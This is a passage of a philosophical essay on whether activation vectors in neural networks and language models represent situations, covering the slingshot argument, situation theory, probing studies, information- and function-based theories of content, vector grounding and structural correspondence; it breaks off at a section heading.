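We can specify contents by the facts that would make them correct only if there are many different facts. A short argument called the slingshot is meant to show that if sentences stand for facts, every true sentence stands for the same one. Perry attributes versions of it to Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. If the argument succeeds, a vector that correctly represents the cups and a vector that correctly represents the kettle stand for the same fact.

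Suppose that red is left of blue and that the kettle is on. Let *c* be short for "the number that is 1 if red is left of blue and 0 otherwise", and *k* for "the number that is 1 if the kettle is on and 0 otherwise". Now consider four true sentences:

1. Red is left of blue.
2. *c* = 1.
3. *k* = 1.
4. The kettle is on.

Sentences 1 and 2 are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so they are assumed to stand for the same fact. Sentence 3 replaces a description in sentence 2 with another description of the same number, which supposedly doesn't change the fact either. Sentences 3 and 4 are again true in the same worlds. It follows that "red is left of blue" and "the kettle is on" stand for the same fact, and the same argument works for any other pair of true sentences.

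In a 1981 paper, Barwise and Perry rejected both kinds of step. They denied that sentences true in the same worlds must stand for the same fact, because such sentences can have different subject matter. Sentence 2, unlike sentence 1, is partly about numbers. Partial situations make this difference precise. Lindström describes a situation in which John walks but which contains no numbers. Similarly, the tabletop can contain no numbers, and so support "red is left of blue" without supporting "*c* = 1".

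Perry gives another reason to reject this kind of step. "Mary is sitting" is true in the same worlds as "Mary is sitting, and Peter either picked a peck of pickled peppers or didn't". If being true in the same worlds gave the two sentences the same content, "Mary is sitting" would be about Peter, and by the same reasoning about everything else.

Whether replacing one description with another changes the fact a sentence stands for depends on what descriptions contribute. Perry compares "the author of *Tom Sawyer* grew up in Missouri" with "the author of *Huckleberry Finn* grew up in Missouri." If a description contributes only the person it picks out, both sentences stand for the fact that Mark Twain grew up in Missouri. If it contributes the condition of having written a certain book, they stand for different facts, and the step from "*c* = 1" to "*k* = 1" then fails for the same reason.

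Kurt Gödel's version is harder to block. It moves from "*a* is F" to "*a* is the thing that is F and is identical to *a*", which brings in no new subject matter such as numbers. Perry credits the philosopher Ken Olson with pointing out that the 1981 reply doesn't fully answer this version. If descriptions contribute only objects, and facts that must exist together are the same fact, there is no obvious way to block the argument. It can be blocked if facts are made up of particular objects and properties, because ⟨F, *a*⟩ and ⟨=, *a*, *a*⟩ are then different facts.

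Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *The Philosophical Insignificance of Godel's Slingshot* argues that it is almost impossible to construct a plausible theory of facts that Gödel's version of the slingshot would refute. According to the review of *Facing Facts* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stephen Neale thinks that defenders of slingshots have overestimated their force and that critics have underestimated it. The slingshot is a poor reason to give up on fine-grained facts, but the most secure way to avoid it is to treat facts as having internal structure.

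### Infon structure and sentence structure

Infons don't bring sentence-like structure back, even though ⟨left of, red cup, blue cup; 1⟩ looks a lot like the formula LeftOf(RedCup, BlueCup). The infon contains the cups themselves rather than symbols for them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics* describes infons as non-linguistic formal objects. The structure of what we use to specify a state also need not be in the state, just as a temperature need not have all the structure of the number that measures it.

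Perry also applies the comparison with measurement to the world. We could describe a checkerboard as sixty-four squares, each red or black, or as eight rows and eight columns, with each row red or black at each column. "Square 10 is red" and "row 2 is red at column 2" then give different infons for what is, in a way, the same patch of red. Perry concludes that facts are more like accurate measurements of situations, made relative to a scheme for dividing those situations up, than like building blocks of the world.

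If Perry is right, the relation-and-argument form belongs to the theorist's scheme, and a vector can represent a situation without having parts for the relation or the cups. But then distinctions that depend only on the scheme also belong to the theorist. We could describe the tabletop as two cups in the relation *left of*, or as one pair of cups with a signed gap of half a metre. The cups layer works the same way under both descriptions, so its activity gives no reason to say its content is one infon rather than the other.

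Situation theory also doesn't settle whether *left of* and *right of* are the same relation, and Lindström objects that the 1983 book has no substantial theory of which properties and relations there are. But partiality separates some contents without such a theory. For example, however we divide up the tabletop, it leaves out the kettle.

According to Lindström, the last part of Barwise and Perry's book treats a mental state as a complex of ideas and concepts, which a person's circumstances link to objects and relations in the world. This account is compatible with a language of thought, and Barwise and Perry did not claim that minds lack structured vehicles. Their theory of content also permits vehicles without sentence-like parts, but examples of these have to come from other work.

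### A microworld in numbers

Some researchers have built such vehicles out of vectors. Stefan Frank and colleagues used them to represent situations in models of how people understand stories. Noortje Venhuizen, Harm Brouwer and colleagues developed a related approach called distributional formal semantics, which *Mapping meaning in the brain's language* (Brouwer, 2025) summarises. The designer chooses a set of propositions and a set of situations in which each proposition is either true or false. A proposition's vector has one entry per situation, which is 1 if the proposition is true there and 0 if it is false.

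Here is a small example with eight equally likely situations:

| Proposition | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | s₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is left of blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The kettle is on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steam is rising | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a vector. We form "the kettle is on and red is left of blue" by multiplying the two rows entry by entry, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). We form "the kettle is not on" by subtracting each entry in the row for "the kettle is on" from 1. Repeating these operations gives a vector for any logical combination of the propositions.

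The vectors also support inference. Steam is rising in two of the eight situations, so its probability is 0.25. The kettle is on in four situations, and steam is rising in two of those, so the probability of steam given that the kettle is on is 0.5. In general, we get the probability of *B* given *A* by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the results, and dividing by the number of 1s in *A*. By this calculation, the kettle is certain to be on if steam is rising, and the probability that the red cup is on the left is 0.5 whether or not the kettle is on.

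A network layer with eight units could carry any of these vectors, and no part of the vector for "red is left of blue" would stand for the red cup. So a system can combine contents with "and", "or" and "not", and draw inferences from them, without sentence-like vehicles. In a 2009 paper, Frank and colleagues used this idea to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained a network to turn sentences about a microworld into situation vectors, and it generalized to new sentences, including some about new situations. They argued that the network was systematic because the world it had learned about was systematic.

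The approach is hard to scale, however, because its basic units are whole propositions. Adding a green cup means adding new propositions about it, and situations that determine whether they are true. Twenty independent propositions already have more than a million possible combinations. Brouwer acknowledges that this quickly becomes intractable and suggests combining the approach with a theory that has separate elements for individuals and events. That would bring back some of the structure the vectors had done without.

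The example also shows how coarse such contents can be. "Steam is rising and the kettle is on" gets the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the same as "steam is rising", because this microworld has no steam without the kettle. If the designer adds a ninth situation with steam coming from a saucepan, the two sentences get different vectors. But "red is left of blue, and the kettle is either on or not on" still has the same vector as "red is left of blue", because every situation, including the new one, is a small complete world in which the kettle is either on or not on.

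Adding a partial situation does distinguish the two statements. Suppose the ninth situation is the tabletop alone, with red on the left. "Red is left of blue" has a 1 there, while the longer statement has a 0 because the tabletop makes neither "the kettle is on" nor "the kettle is not on" true. But subtracting from 1 no longer gives the right vector for "not", since both kettle statements now need a 0 in the ninth place. So each proposition needs one vector for the situations that make it true and another for those that make it false.

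In all these versions, the designer assigns the contents. If we relabel "the kettle is on" as "the radio is on" and "steam is rising" as "music is playing", every vector and probability stays the same. Distributional formal semantics shows that vectors can encode situations, but nobody has labeled the states of a trained network, so we need some other reason to say that they represent the kettle rather than the radio.

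### Soames's objection

The philosopher Scott Soames objects to any theory that identifies a content with the set of circumstances in which it is true. The argument dates from 1987, and Soames (2007), in *Why Propositions Can’t be Sets of Truth-Supporting Circumstances*, restates it as applying no matter how fine-grained the circumstances are. It uses the two old names for Venus. Suppose an ancient astronomer believes that "Hesperus" names Hesperus and "Phosphorus" names Phosphorus, but doesn't know that they are the same planet. Soames reasons as follows:

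1. A name contributes only the object it refers to. So the astronomer believes that "Hesperus" names Venus and "Phosphorus" names Venus.
2. In any circumstance where both names name Venus, there is something that both name. Adding "and there is something that both names name" therefore leaves the set of circumstances unchanged, so the astronomer believes the longer statement too.
3. Someone who believes "A and B" believes B. So the astronomer believes that there is something both names name.

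But the astronomer doesn't believe this, and might well deny it. Making situations partial doesn't block the argument, since any situation that includes Venus having both names also includes something having both names.

Lindström reports that Barwise and Perry reply to the first step by accepting that someone who believes Hesperus is visible in the evening also believes that Phosphorus is. They say that putting it that way is merely misleading. This reply is less convincing for the conclusion of Soames's argument, which mentions no planet by name. If the astronomer sincerely denies that anything has both names, it is hard to see why taking the denial at face value would be misleading.

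Another reply is to allow impossible circumstances, in which both names refer to Venus and yet nothing has both names. *impossible worlds semantics* (2009) considers whether this could rescue the view that propositions are sets of worlds. Allowing such circumstances would block the second step, but it has a serious drawback. If circumstances need not obey the ordinary rules for "there is something" or "and", then for any two sentences there can be a circumstance in which one is true and the other is not. The sets would then be as fine-grained as sentences only because we had used sentences to choose their members.

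Lindström suggests a more modest change, counting the situations that make a statement false as well as those that make it true. On Lindström's rules, this too blocks the second step. Take a situation that doesn't include Venus and in which nothing present has the name "Hesperus". It makes "there is something that both names name" false, and so also the longer statement. But it doesn't make the shorter statement false, because it settles nothing about Venus, so the two statements have different contents. However, Lindström shows that counterintuitive results return if the language has a word for "it is true that", defined so that "it is true that A" is false wherever A is not true. Statements built from parts of this form are either true or false in every situation, so logically equivalent ones again have the same content.

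One could also deny that believing "A and B" requires believing B. Some of the formal theories of belief that Lindström considers don't require it. But it would be odd to say someone believes the cup is red and chipped without believing it is chipped.

Many philosophers have instead adopted structured propositions. Theories that use them can give different contents to sentences true in exactly the same circumstances, as Georgi notes in *Propositions, representation, and truth*. Perry also moved in this direction. The encyclopedia entry *Propositional Attitudes* describes his 1989 theory with Mark Crimmins, on which a belief report relates a person to a structured proposition and also gives information about the ideas through which the person believes it. Jago (2016), in *Propositions as Truthmaker Conditions*, stays closer to situations by treating a proposition as the set of possible states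 of affairs that would make it true. Jago argues that this is fine-grained enough, although it requires an account of merely possible states of affairs.

Soames's argument concerns reports of human belief, and a network's states need not behave like beliefs, but the argument still applies to situation vectors. If "A" and "A and B" have the same vector, a process that uses only the vector can't respond differently to them. When a trained network does respond differently to two such statements, the difference must come from something other than the situation vector, which could be a finer content or the vehicles alone.

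### Entity states in language models

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for something like situation vectors in two trained language models, the transformers BART and T5, which had learned from text alone. They defined a situation as a complete specification of the properties and relations of a set of entities, and an information state as the set of situations compatible with a text. A proposition can be true in all of these situations, false in all of them, or true in only some, in which case its value is unknown. Information states therefore leave questions open, as Barwise and Perry's situations do.

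Li and colleagues used two collections of text. In Alchemy, a passage lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. In TextWorld, a text-based game, a player moves through rooms and handles objects such as keys and chests. The researchers trained the models further to predict how such passages continue, froze the models, and trained a linear probe to read off each entity's state at the end of the passage. In Alchemy, they gave the probe only the vectors for the words that describe a beaker's initial contents, so it could recover the final contents only if the model had updated those vectors using the later instructions.

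The table compares the probe on T5 with the same kind of probe on an untrained network and with guessing that nothing has changed since the start. The figures are percentages of correct answers for single entities and for whole states, which count as correct only if every entity is right.

| | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
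| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess "no change" | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The scores for single entities are weaker evidence than they look, because most beakers don't change in a typical passage, and a baseline that always guesses "no change" gets nearly two-thirds of them right. The scores for whole states are better evidence that the trained models had kept track of what happened, though the models were still wrong about most Alchemy states. These results show that training on text can produce such states, but not how accurate the states can become, because the models tested are now far behind the best.

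Li and colleagues also tested whether the models used this information. They took two passages with the same beginning, one ending with the first beaker empty and the other with the second beaker empty. They then replaced the vectors for the second beaker in the first passage with those from the other passage. The combined vectors matched no text the model had been given, but if they represented the beakers' contents, they should now represent both beakers as empty. Of the instructions T5 generated from the combined vectors, 75.4 percent made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two original passages. For BART, the figure was 57.7 percent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 percent.

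This is good evidence that the vectors carried information about the beakers that affected what the model wrote, but weaker evidence about which entity each vector represented. In Alchemy, reading a beaker's state from the description of a different beaker was barely more accurate than guessing the most common state. But in TextWorld, the probe could read the state of a chest from the word "key" almost as well as from the word "chest". Accuracy for single entities fell only from 94.6 to 93.2 percent for T5, so the vector for "key" might represent the key or the whole room.

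The probe also depended on a list of propositions supplied by the researchers. They wrote each one as an English phrase, such as "the chest is open", and the probe only had to classify whether it was true. The later "propositional probes" instead assemble statements from information in the activations. Other tests on Alchemy were less favourable. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated the state of the world through a model's own predictions, and its results were contrary to those of Li and colleagues. Adding descriptions of the state to the training text improved both how accurately the model tracked the state and how well it predicted the text, which suggests that after ordinary training the model lacked some of this information or did not use it.

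### A formal semantics for transformers

In the more recent *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) start instead from the architecture. They assign contents to vectors and then work out what each operation in a transformer does to them. They assume that a representational vector refers to one object, that each position in the vector stands for a property, and that the number at that position is the value of the property for that object.

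We could apply this to the cups layer by saying that (0, 0.5) refers to the red cup. The first position stands for *how far right of the blue cup* and the second for *how far left of the blue cup*. The framework has objects and properties but no separate place for relations, so the blue cup has to appear inside the properties. When Giunti and Garavaglia apply the framework to transformers, the object is a token (a word or piece of a word), so the semantics is about language and not about the things the text describes.

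They give the network's weights a different role, which is to specify how strongly one property implies another. The weights don't refer to anything. In an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, the output still refers to the word the head is processing, while its properties come from the vectors the head combines. On their account, this would be true even if the head used different arithmetic, as long as the parts kept their roles.

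Giunti and Garavaglia's treatment of residual connections shows how much of the content comes from these assignments. At a residual connection, a transformer adds a module's output to the vector that went into the module. If the input is (0, 0.5) and the output is (0.2, 0), the sum is (0.2, 0.5), and swapping the two vectors wouldn't change it. But Giunti and Garavaglia treat one vector as the thing transformed and the other as the transformation, and give the sum the properties of the module's output. If the roles were reversed, the same sum would have different properties.

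This framework allows arbitrarily fine-grained contents, because two properties can differ even if they always have the same values. For example, *how far left of the blue cup* and *how far the blue cup is to the right* could count as two properties, and the arithmetic would fit either. Giunti and Garavaglia say explicitly that they don't explain why one property is the right interpretation of a position. They leave that to a theory of what grounds content, and the candidates they list include causal and informational relations and a system's history.

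## The case that information and training history fix content

Giunti and Garavaglia leave it to other theories to explain why a position in a vector stands for one property and not another. The best-developed of these theories appeal to the information a state carries and to the reason the system has that state. They don't rely on a designer's labels, and they allow a vector to be about cups even if none of its parts stand for cups.

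### Information and the most specific content

The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out the role of information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Dretske held that a state carries the information that *p* if and only if the state, together with suitable background conditions, makes the probability of *p* equal to 1.

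Suppose a camera films a conveyor belt in a factory that paints every cup it makes. One unit of a network is active exactly when a cup is in view. Of every 100 places on the belt, 20 hold cups (five of them red), 15 hold other coloured objects, 15 hold colourless ones, and 50 are empty.

| What is in view | Probability beforehand | Probability if the unit is active |
|---|---|---|
| An object | 0.50 | 1 |
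| A coloured object | 0.35 | 1 |
| A cup | 0.20 | 1 |
| A red cup | 0.05 | 0.25 |

So the active unit carries the information that there is a cup, that there is a coloured object, and that there is an object. Dretske called the last two *nested* in the first. In this factory every cup is a coloured object, so no signal can carry "cup" without carrying "coloured object". The reverse doesn't hold, because a coloured object might be a spoon.

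Dretske proposed that a state's content is the most specific piece of information it carries, with all the others nested in it. He says the state carries that piece in *digital* form and the nested pieces in *analog* form, though these terms have nothing to do with ones and zeros. The most specific information the unit carries is that there is a cup, so it represents a cup and not just an object. The camera's image carries that information only in analog form, because it also shows the cup's colour and the angle of its handle, details that the unit discards.

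The same rule applies to the cups layer. The most specific information that (0, 0.5) carries about the cups is that red is exactly half a metre to the left of blue. A later unit that outputs 1 when the layer's second number is positive and 0 otherwise carries "red is left of blue" in digital form.

But the rule doesn't always select a single content. In a factory that paints every cup, "cup" and "painted cup" are nested in each other, so neither is more specific. "Red is left of blue" and "blue is right of red" are nested in each other in every environment.

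Dretske defended requiring a probability of 1 partly by considering chains of signals. If each of three links is 90 percent reliable, and they fail independently, all three hold only about 73 percent of the time, so information would be lost as people passed it on. But hardly any trained network meets Dretske's standard, and some theorists require only that a state raise the probability of what it carries information about. This weaker definition undermines Dretske's rule. The active unit raises the probability of a red cup from 0.05 to 0.25, so it would carry the information that there is a red cup. It would also carry the more specific information that there is a chipped red cup, and there is no obvious limit to how specific the information could be.

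### How function makes error possible

On Dretske's definition, no state can carry false information. If bowls sometimes activate the unit, the probability that a cup is present when the unit is active is below 1, and the unit carries at most the information that there is a cup or a bowl. This is the same problem as with the frog and the bee. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Dretske's solution was to let a learning period fix the content. A state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of that period, so if it represents cups by then and a bowl triggers it later, the state is false.

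Training is an obvious learning period for a network, but it rarely produces a detector that makes no mistakes. Jerry Fodor also objected that if a bowl would have activated a cup-detecting unit, but the trainer never showed the system one, it is doubtful that the unit carried the information "cup" even during training.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that a system can acquire the function of responding to a signal only if it already has a suitable causal organization. The objection seems less troubling for artificial networks than for minds, because an untrained network already has layers, random weights and a procedure for adjusting them, none of which has to represent anything.

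Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain error by appealing to biological function. On the leading account, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it still exists. Past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, so hearts have the function of pumping, and a heart that stops is failing to perform its function. Similarly, if training preserved the unit because it was active when cups were present, its function is to be active for cups, and it misrepresents when a bowl activates it.

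A state need not perform its function often. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that prey animals can tolerate many false alarms, because missing one predator may be fatal. An alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten can still represent a predator if the correct alarms explain why evolution preserved it, though by Dretske's 1981 definition it would not carry the information that a predator is near. Dretske later gave function a central role in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

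Millikan and Neander tie content to function in different ways. For Neander, a state represents the features of the environment that it has the function of responding to, so a toad's prey detector represents something small, dark and moving. For Millikan, a state represents what must be true for the parts of the system that use it to succeed in the normal way. Suppose our unit responds to anything with a handle and an open top, and triggers a robot arm that packs cups. Neander's approach suggests the content "thing with a handle and an open top", while Millikan's suggests "cup", because the packing succeeds only with cups. Responding to a jug would therefore be an error on Millikan's approach but not on Neander's.

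Training also has to be the kind of process that can establish functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it is, because weights that reduce the network's error persist, much as useful traits persist under natural selection. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random while training moves each weight in a direction that lowers the error. Training also changes one network instead of choosing among many, but some theories, including Nicholas Shea's, already allow an individual's learning to establish functions.

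### Harding's criteria for networks

Jacqueline Harding's 2023 paper on representation in language processing turns these ideas into conditions that researchers can test. A pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
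- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can get the property wrong.

Experiments on whether a model represents a subject as singular or plural can test for information with a probe, for use by erasing what the probe reads, and for misrepresentation by correcting a faulty activation to see whether the verb changes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar test with the prompt "I ate these". Changing the vector for "these" from plural to singular should make "apple" more likely than "apples".

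The details of these tests matter when two properties usually occur together. In most sentences, the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both singular or both plural, so a test on ordinary sentences might not show which noun the model uses to choose the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet", the two nouns differ in number, so the model's choice between "is" and "are" after this phrase shows which one it uses.

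Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report Harding's argument that one popular erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, can't distinguish an intended content from a confounding one. The method trains a linear probe, removes the part of the activations that the probe relies on, and repeats the process with new probes. If the two kinds of number are correlated in the data, the method may remove information about both, so subsequent errors in the model's verbs don't show which one the model had been using.

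*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes our descriptions of networks less general. A vector might represent grammatical number relative to choosing verbs but not relative to translation. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's behaviour by itself. That may be so, but without the possibility of error, nothing separates a state that represents a plural subject from one that merely tends to occur with plural subjects. The task also supplies a standard of error, since reading a plural subject as singular leads to the wrong verb.

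### The octopus argument

A language model receives words, so its states can easily carry information about grammatical number, but it is harder to see how they could be about objects such as cups. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning, even in principle.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It handles small talk well. Then the castaway invents a coconut catapult and asks for advice about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail at this point, because it has no way to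 connect the words with coconuts or anything else on land.

This prediction about behaviour has held up poorly, since language models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note. They therefore consider a harder version in which the castaways never notice the replacement. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to mean something only because people interpret them that way.

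In 1990, Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A network has vectors instead of words, but if all its vectors come from text, it seems to be in the same position. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this version the vector grounding problem.

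### Grounding through text and fine-tuning

Researchers use "grounding" in several senses, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only one is relevant here, the connection between a representation and what it represents. Linking the word "cup" to an image stored in the same system isn't enough, because something must still connect the image to cups. On their account, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

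Text can supply the information indirectly. People write about cups partly because they see and use them, so patterns in text depend on what cups are like. Human thoughts often rely on indirect information too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have passed on what they know. The thing represented also doesn't have to cause the state that represents it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a barometer, whose reading represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure leads to both.

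These links are looser than Dretske's definition allows. People also write lies, jokes and fiction, so a model's state almost never makes a fact about the world certain. On a looser definition, the state carries information about many things, including the habits of writers. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such links are easy to find, so the argument depends mostly on function.

Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a common version, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. People usually judge the answers partly on factual accuracy. Suppose an internal state helps the model say correctly where the Eiffel Tower is, and training preserves the state for that reason. The state then has the function of carrying information about the tower, and fails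 at it when it leads the model to place the tower in Rome. The model need not be accurate overall, just as prey animals need not be right about most predators.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Many sentences can describe the same situation. For example, "Red is left of blue" and "the blue cup is to the right of the red one" can describe the same arrangement of cups. A model could memorize what tends to follow each sentence, but keeping track of the arrangement is more efficient. Training on prediction may therefore favour states that track the arrangement, and the best evidence for this comes from models trained on board games such as Othello. Millière and Buckner add that inferring from a model's training objective that it only predicts words is a mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy.

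Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees about which sense of grounding matters but considers the problem unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on how the text came about and why training preserved certain states, which are facts whether or not any text describes them. A sceptic might point out that describing how the word "cup" connects to cups doesn't create the connection, but their argument doesn't depend on such descriptions.

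The octopus may lack the kind of history that Coelho Mollo and Millière require. Goldstein and Levinstein think it clearly carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what the castaways will say about it, but they find it unclear whether any process has shaped its states to track the catapult. The octopus would have the required history if the castaways rewarded only advice that produced working catapults and it learned from these rewards. Williams instead appeals to shared structure to answer the octopus argument.

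### Why cameras and bodies are not the deciding factor

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient to solve the problem. They imagine a model trained on recordings of everything that people see, hear and do. It would form rich connections between words, images and movements, but its task would still be to predict the next piece of a recording. Having more kinds of input doesn't by itself give its states the function of tracking anything beyond the recordings.

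Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about real systems. SayCan uses a language model to break instructions into steps that a robot can carry out. The language model doesn't learn from the robot's successes and failures, so connecting it to the robot doesn't change what its states are about. Other robot systems train the network on whether its actions achieve their goals. In a 2026 blog post about their article, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics as an example. They think such training can give internal states new functions connected to physical success.

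The argument is less convincing for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it a poor candidate for grounding because its training doesn't reward representing the world accurately. But tracking cups is presumably an economical way to match photographs of cups with their captions. If economy can give a text predictor's states the function of tracking the world, it can probably do the same for CLIP's.

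### Swampman and copied networks

If content depends on history, two systems can be internally identical but differ in what they represent. In the standard example, which the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. This Swampman behaves exactly as the person would, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped its states. On theories like Millikan's, its states therefore have no content.

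The case is less far-fetched for networks. The cups layer has only four weights, which are 1, −1, −1 and 1. A program that picks each weight at random from −1, 0 and 1 will produce this layer once in 81 attempts on average. Suppose training produces one copy of the layer and the random program produces another. Probes and interventions give identical results on both, but only the trained copy has a history that gives (0, 0.5) the function of tracking the cups.

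Companies routinely copy a trained network's weights onto many machines. These copies have not gone through training themselves, but unlike accidental duplicates, they have their weights because training preserved those weights in the original. Similarly, an embryo's heart has the function of pumping before its first beat because of what its ancestors' hearts did. Defenders of a selection-based theory can therefore hold that copies inherit the original's contents and that only accidental duplicates lack them.

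Shea accepts that Swampman would at first have no settled contents, but holds that it would acquire them by interacting with its surroundings and learning from the results. This answer is hard to apply to a network whose weights no longer change, but a person can still select such a network. If an engineer tests 81 random layers and keeps the one that reports the cups correctly, that layer's success with the cups explains why the engineer still has it.

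It remains odd that two identical layers could differ in content until someone chooses to keep one of them. Defenders can reply that content explains why a system with such states succeeds and why anyone should have expected it to, while the arithmetic already explains how a layer turns inputs into outputs. On this view, the accidental layer's first successes are luck. The reply has a practical drawback, because researchers who study a network without knowing its history couldn't establish what its states represent.

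### How finely training can select a content

A training objective can distinguish two contents only if tracking one rather than the other changes how well the network performs. Suppose every training scene shows a red cup beside a blue cup, and only the left-hand cup stands on a saucer. The network then scores the same whether a unit tracks "red is left of blue" or "red is on a saucer". Adding scenes without saucers would separate these contents. But no scene could separate "red is left of blue" from "blue is right of red", so training can't select one over the other.

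Training history helps more with the faulty camera, which swaps its two measurements. If training scored the network's reports against the cups' real positions, the network's success depended on the cups, so there is good reason to call a report based on swapped measurements wrong. If training scored the reports against the camera's readings, the same report is correct, even though the activations could be identical in both cases.

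For chatbots, the most worrying rival to truth as the content of an internal state is acceptance by the people who rate the answers. Raters reward answers they believe, which are not always true. A state that tracks whether a rater would accept a statement does as well in training as one that tracks whether the statement is true, and better where raters are mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore most secure where raters check answers against the facts, and weakest where they go by how convincing an answer sounds.

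Networks sometimes make distinctions that their training data did not require. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. The rules "agree with the subject" and "agree with the noun beside the verb" fitted this text equally well. Yet the models still made the verb agree with the subject when many words separated the subject and verb. A defender of the historical approach can say that training preserved a mechanism that responded to subjects, so the mechanism's states represent the subject's number. But we know this from how the models handle new sentences, not from what training rewarded.

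Coelho Mollo and Millière do not see rival contents as a serious problem. They treat theories of content as scientific theories, to be judged by what they explain, and think the traditional demand for a uniquely determined content is misguided. In their blog post, they also suggest that networks' contents may be partly alien. A model may track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do. "Cup" might then be only the nearest English word for what a unit trained on cups has the function of tracking.

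## The case that content comes from shared structure

Structural theorists ask whether the relations among a whole set of states match relations among things in the world, whereas philosophers who appeal to information and training history usually ask what an individual state tracks. On a road map, for example, the dots for two towns are close together if the towns are. One unlabelled dot could stand for any town, but its distances from the other dots may leave only one candidate. If activation vectors worked like these dots, they could represent where several cups stand without having the structure of a sentence.

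### Matching relations

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls a match of this kind a structural correspondence. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. A function *f* that assigns one thing to each vehicle is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ:

V(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) if and only if H(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ))

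On a map, V could be "less than 5 centimetres from" and H "less than 5 kilometres from". A function that preserves relations in this way is a homomorphism. It is an isomorphism if it also pairs the vehicles with the things one to one. Shea uses homomorphism because a system might have two vehicles for the same place. V and H can be very different relations. For example, distances between activation vectors could match differences between colours or gaps between dates.

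Structural theorists disagree about how far a structural match alone determines content. In a 1996 book, Robert Cummins held that a representation represents whatever it is isomorphic to. On his view, mistakes come from how a system uses a representation, as when a driver uses an accurate map of Leeds to get around York. In 2004, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie also grounded content in a match between relations among representational vehicles and relations among the things they represent, but they also gave a role to how the system interprets its vehicles. Shea holds that a match contributes to content only if the system exploits it, and that many representations get their content from correlation instead.

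The standard example is the place cell, a neuron in the rat's hippocampus that fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Correlation is enough to explain how a single cell could represent a place. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, although the cells do not form a miniature map in the brain, since neighbouring cells need not represent neighbouring places. When a rat rests or is about to move, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes, including routes to food.

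The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. In Shea's simplified version, the brain runs through several sequences that end at the food, and the rat follows the shortest. This works because cells that activate one another correspond to places that are close together. Shea concludes that co-activation of two cells represents that the corresponding places are near each other.

Correlation doesn't fully explain what a cell stands for. If a new cell formed links with the cells for two neighbouring places, it would stand for somewhere nearby even if it had never fired there. A structural match can be useful even when it arises by chance. Shea borrows Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail carries no information about Churchill, but someone who noticed the likeness could use it to compare the length of Churchill's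 nose with the distance between his eyes.

### How much structure can settle

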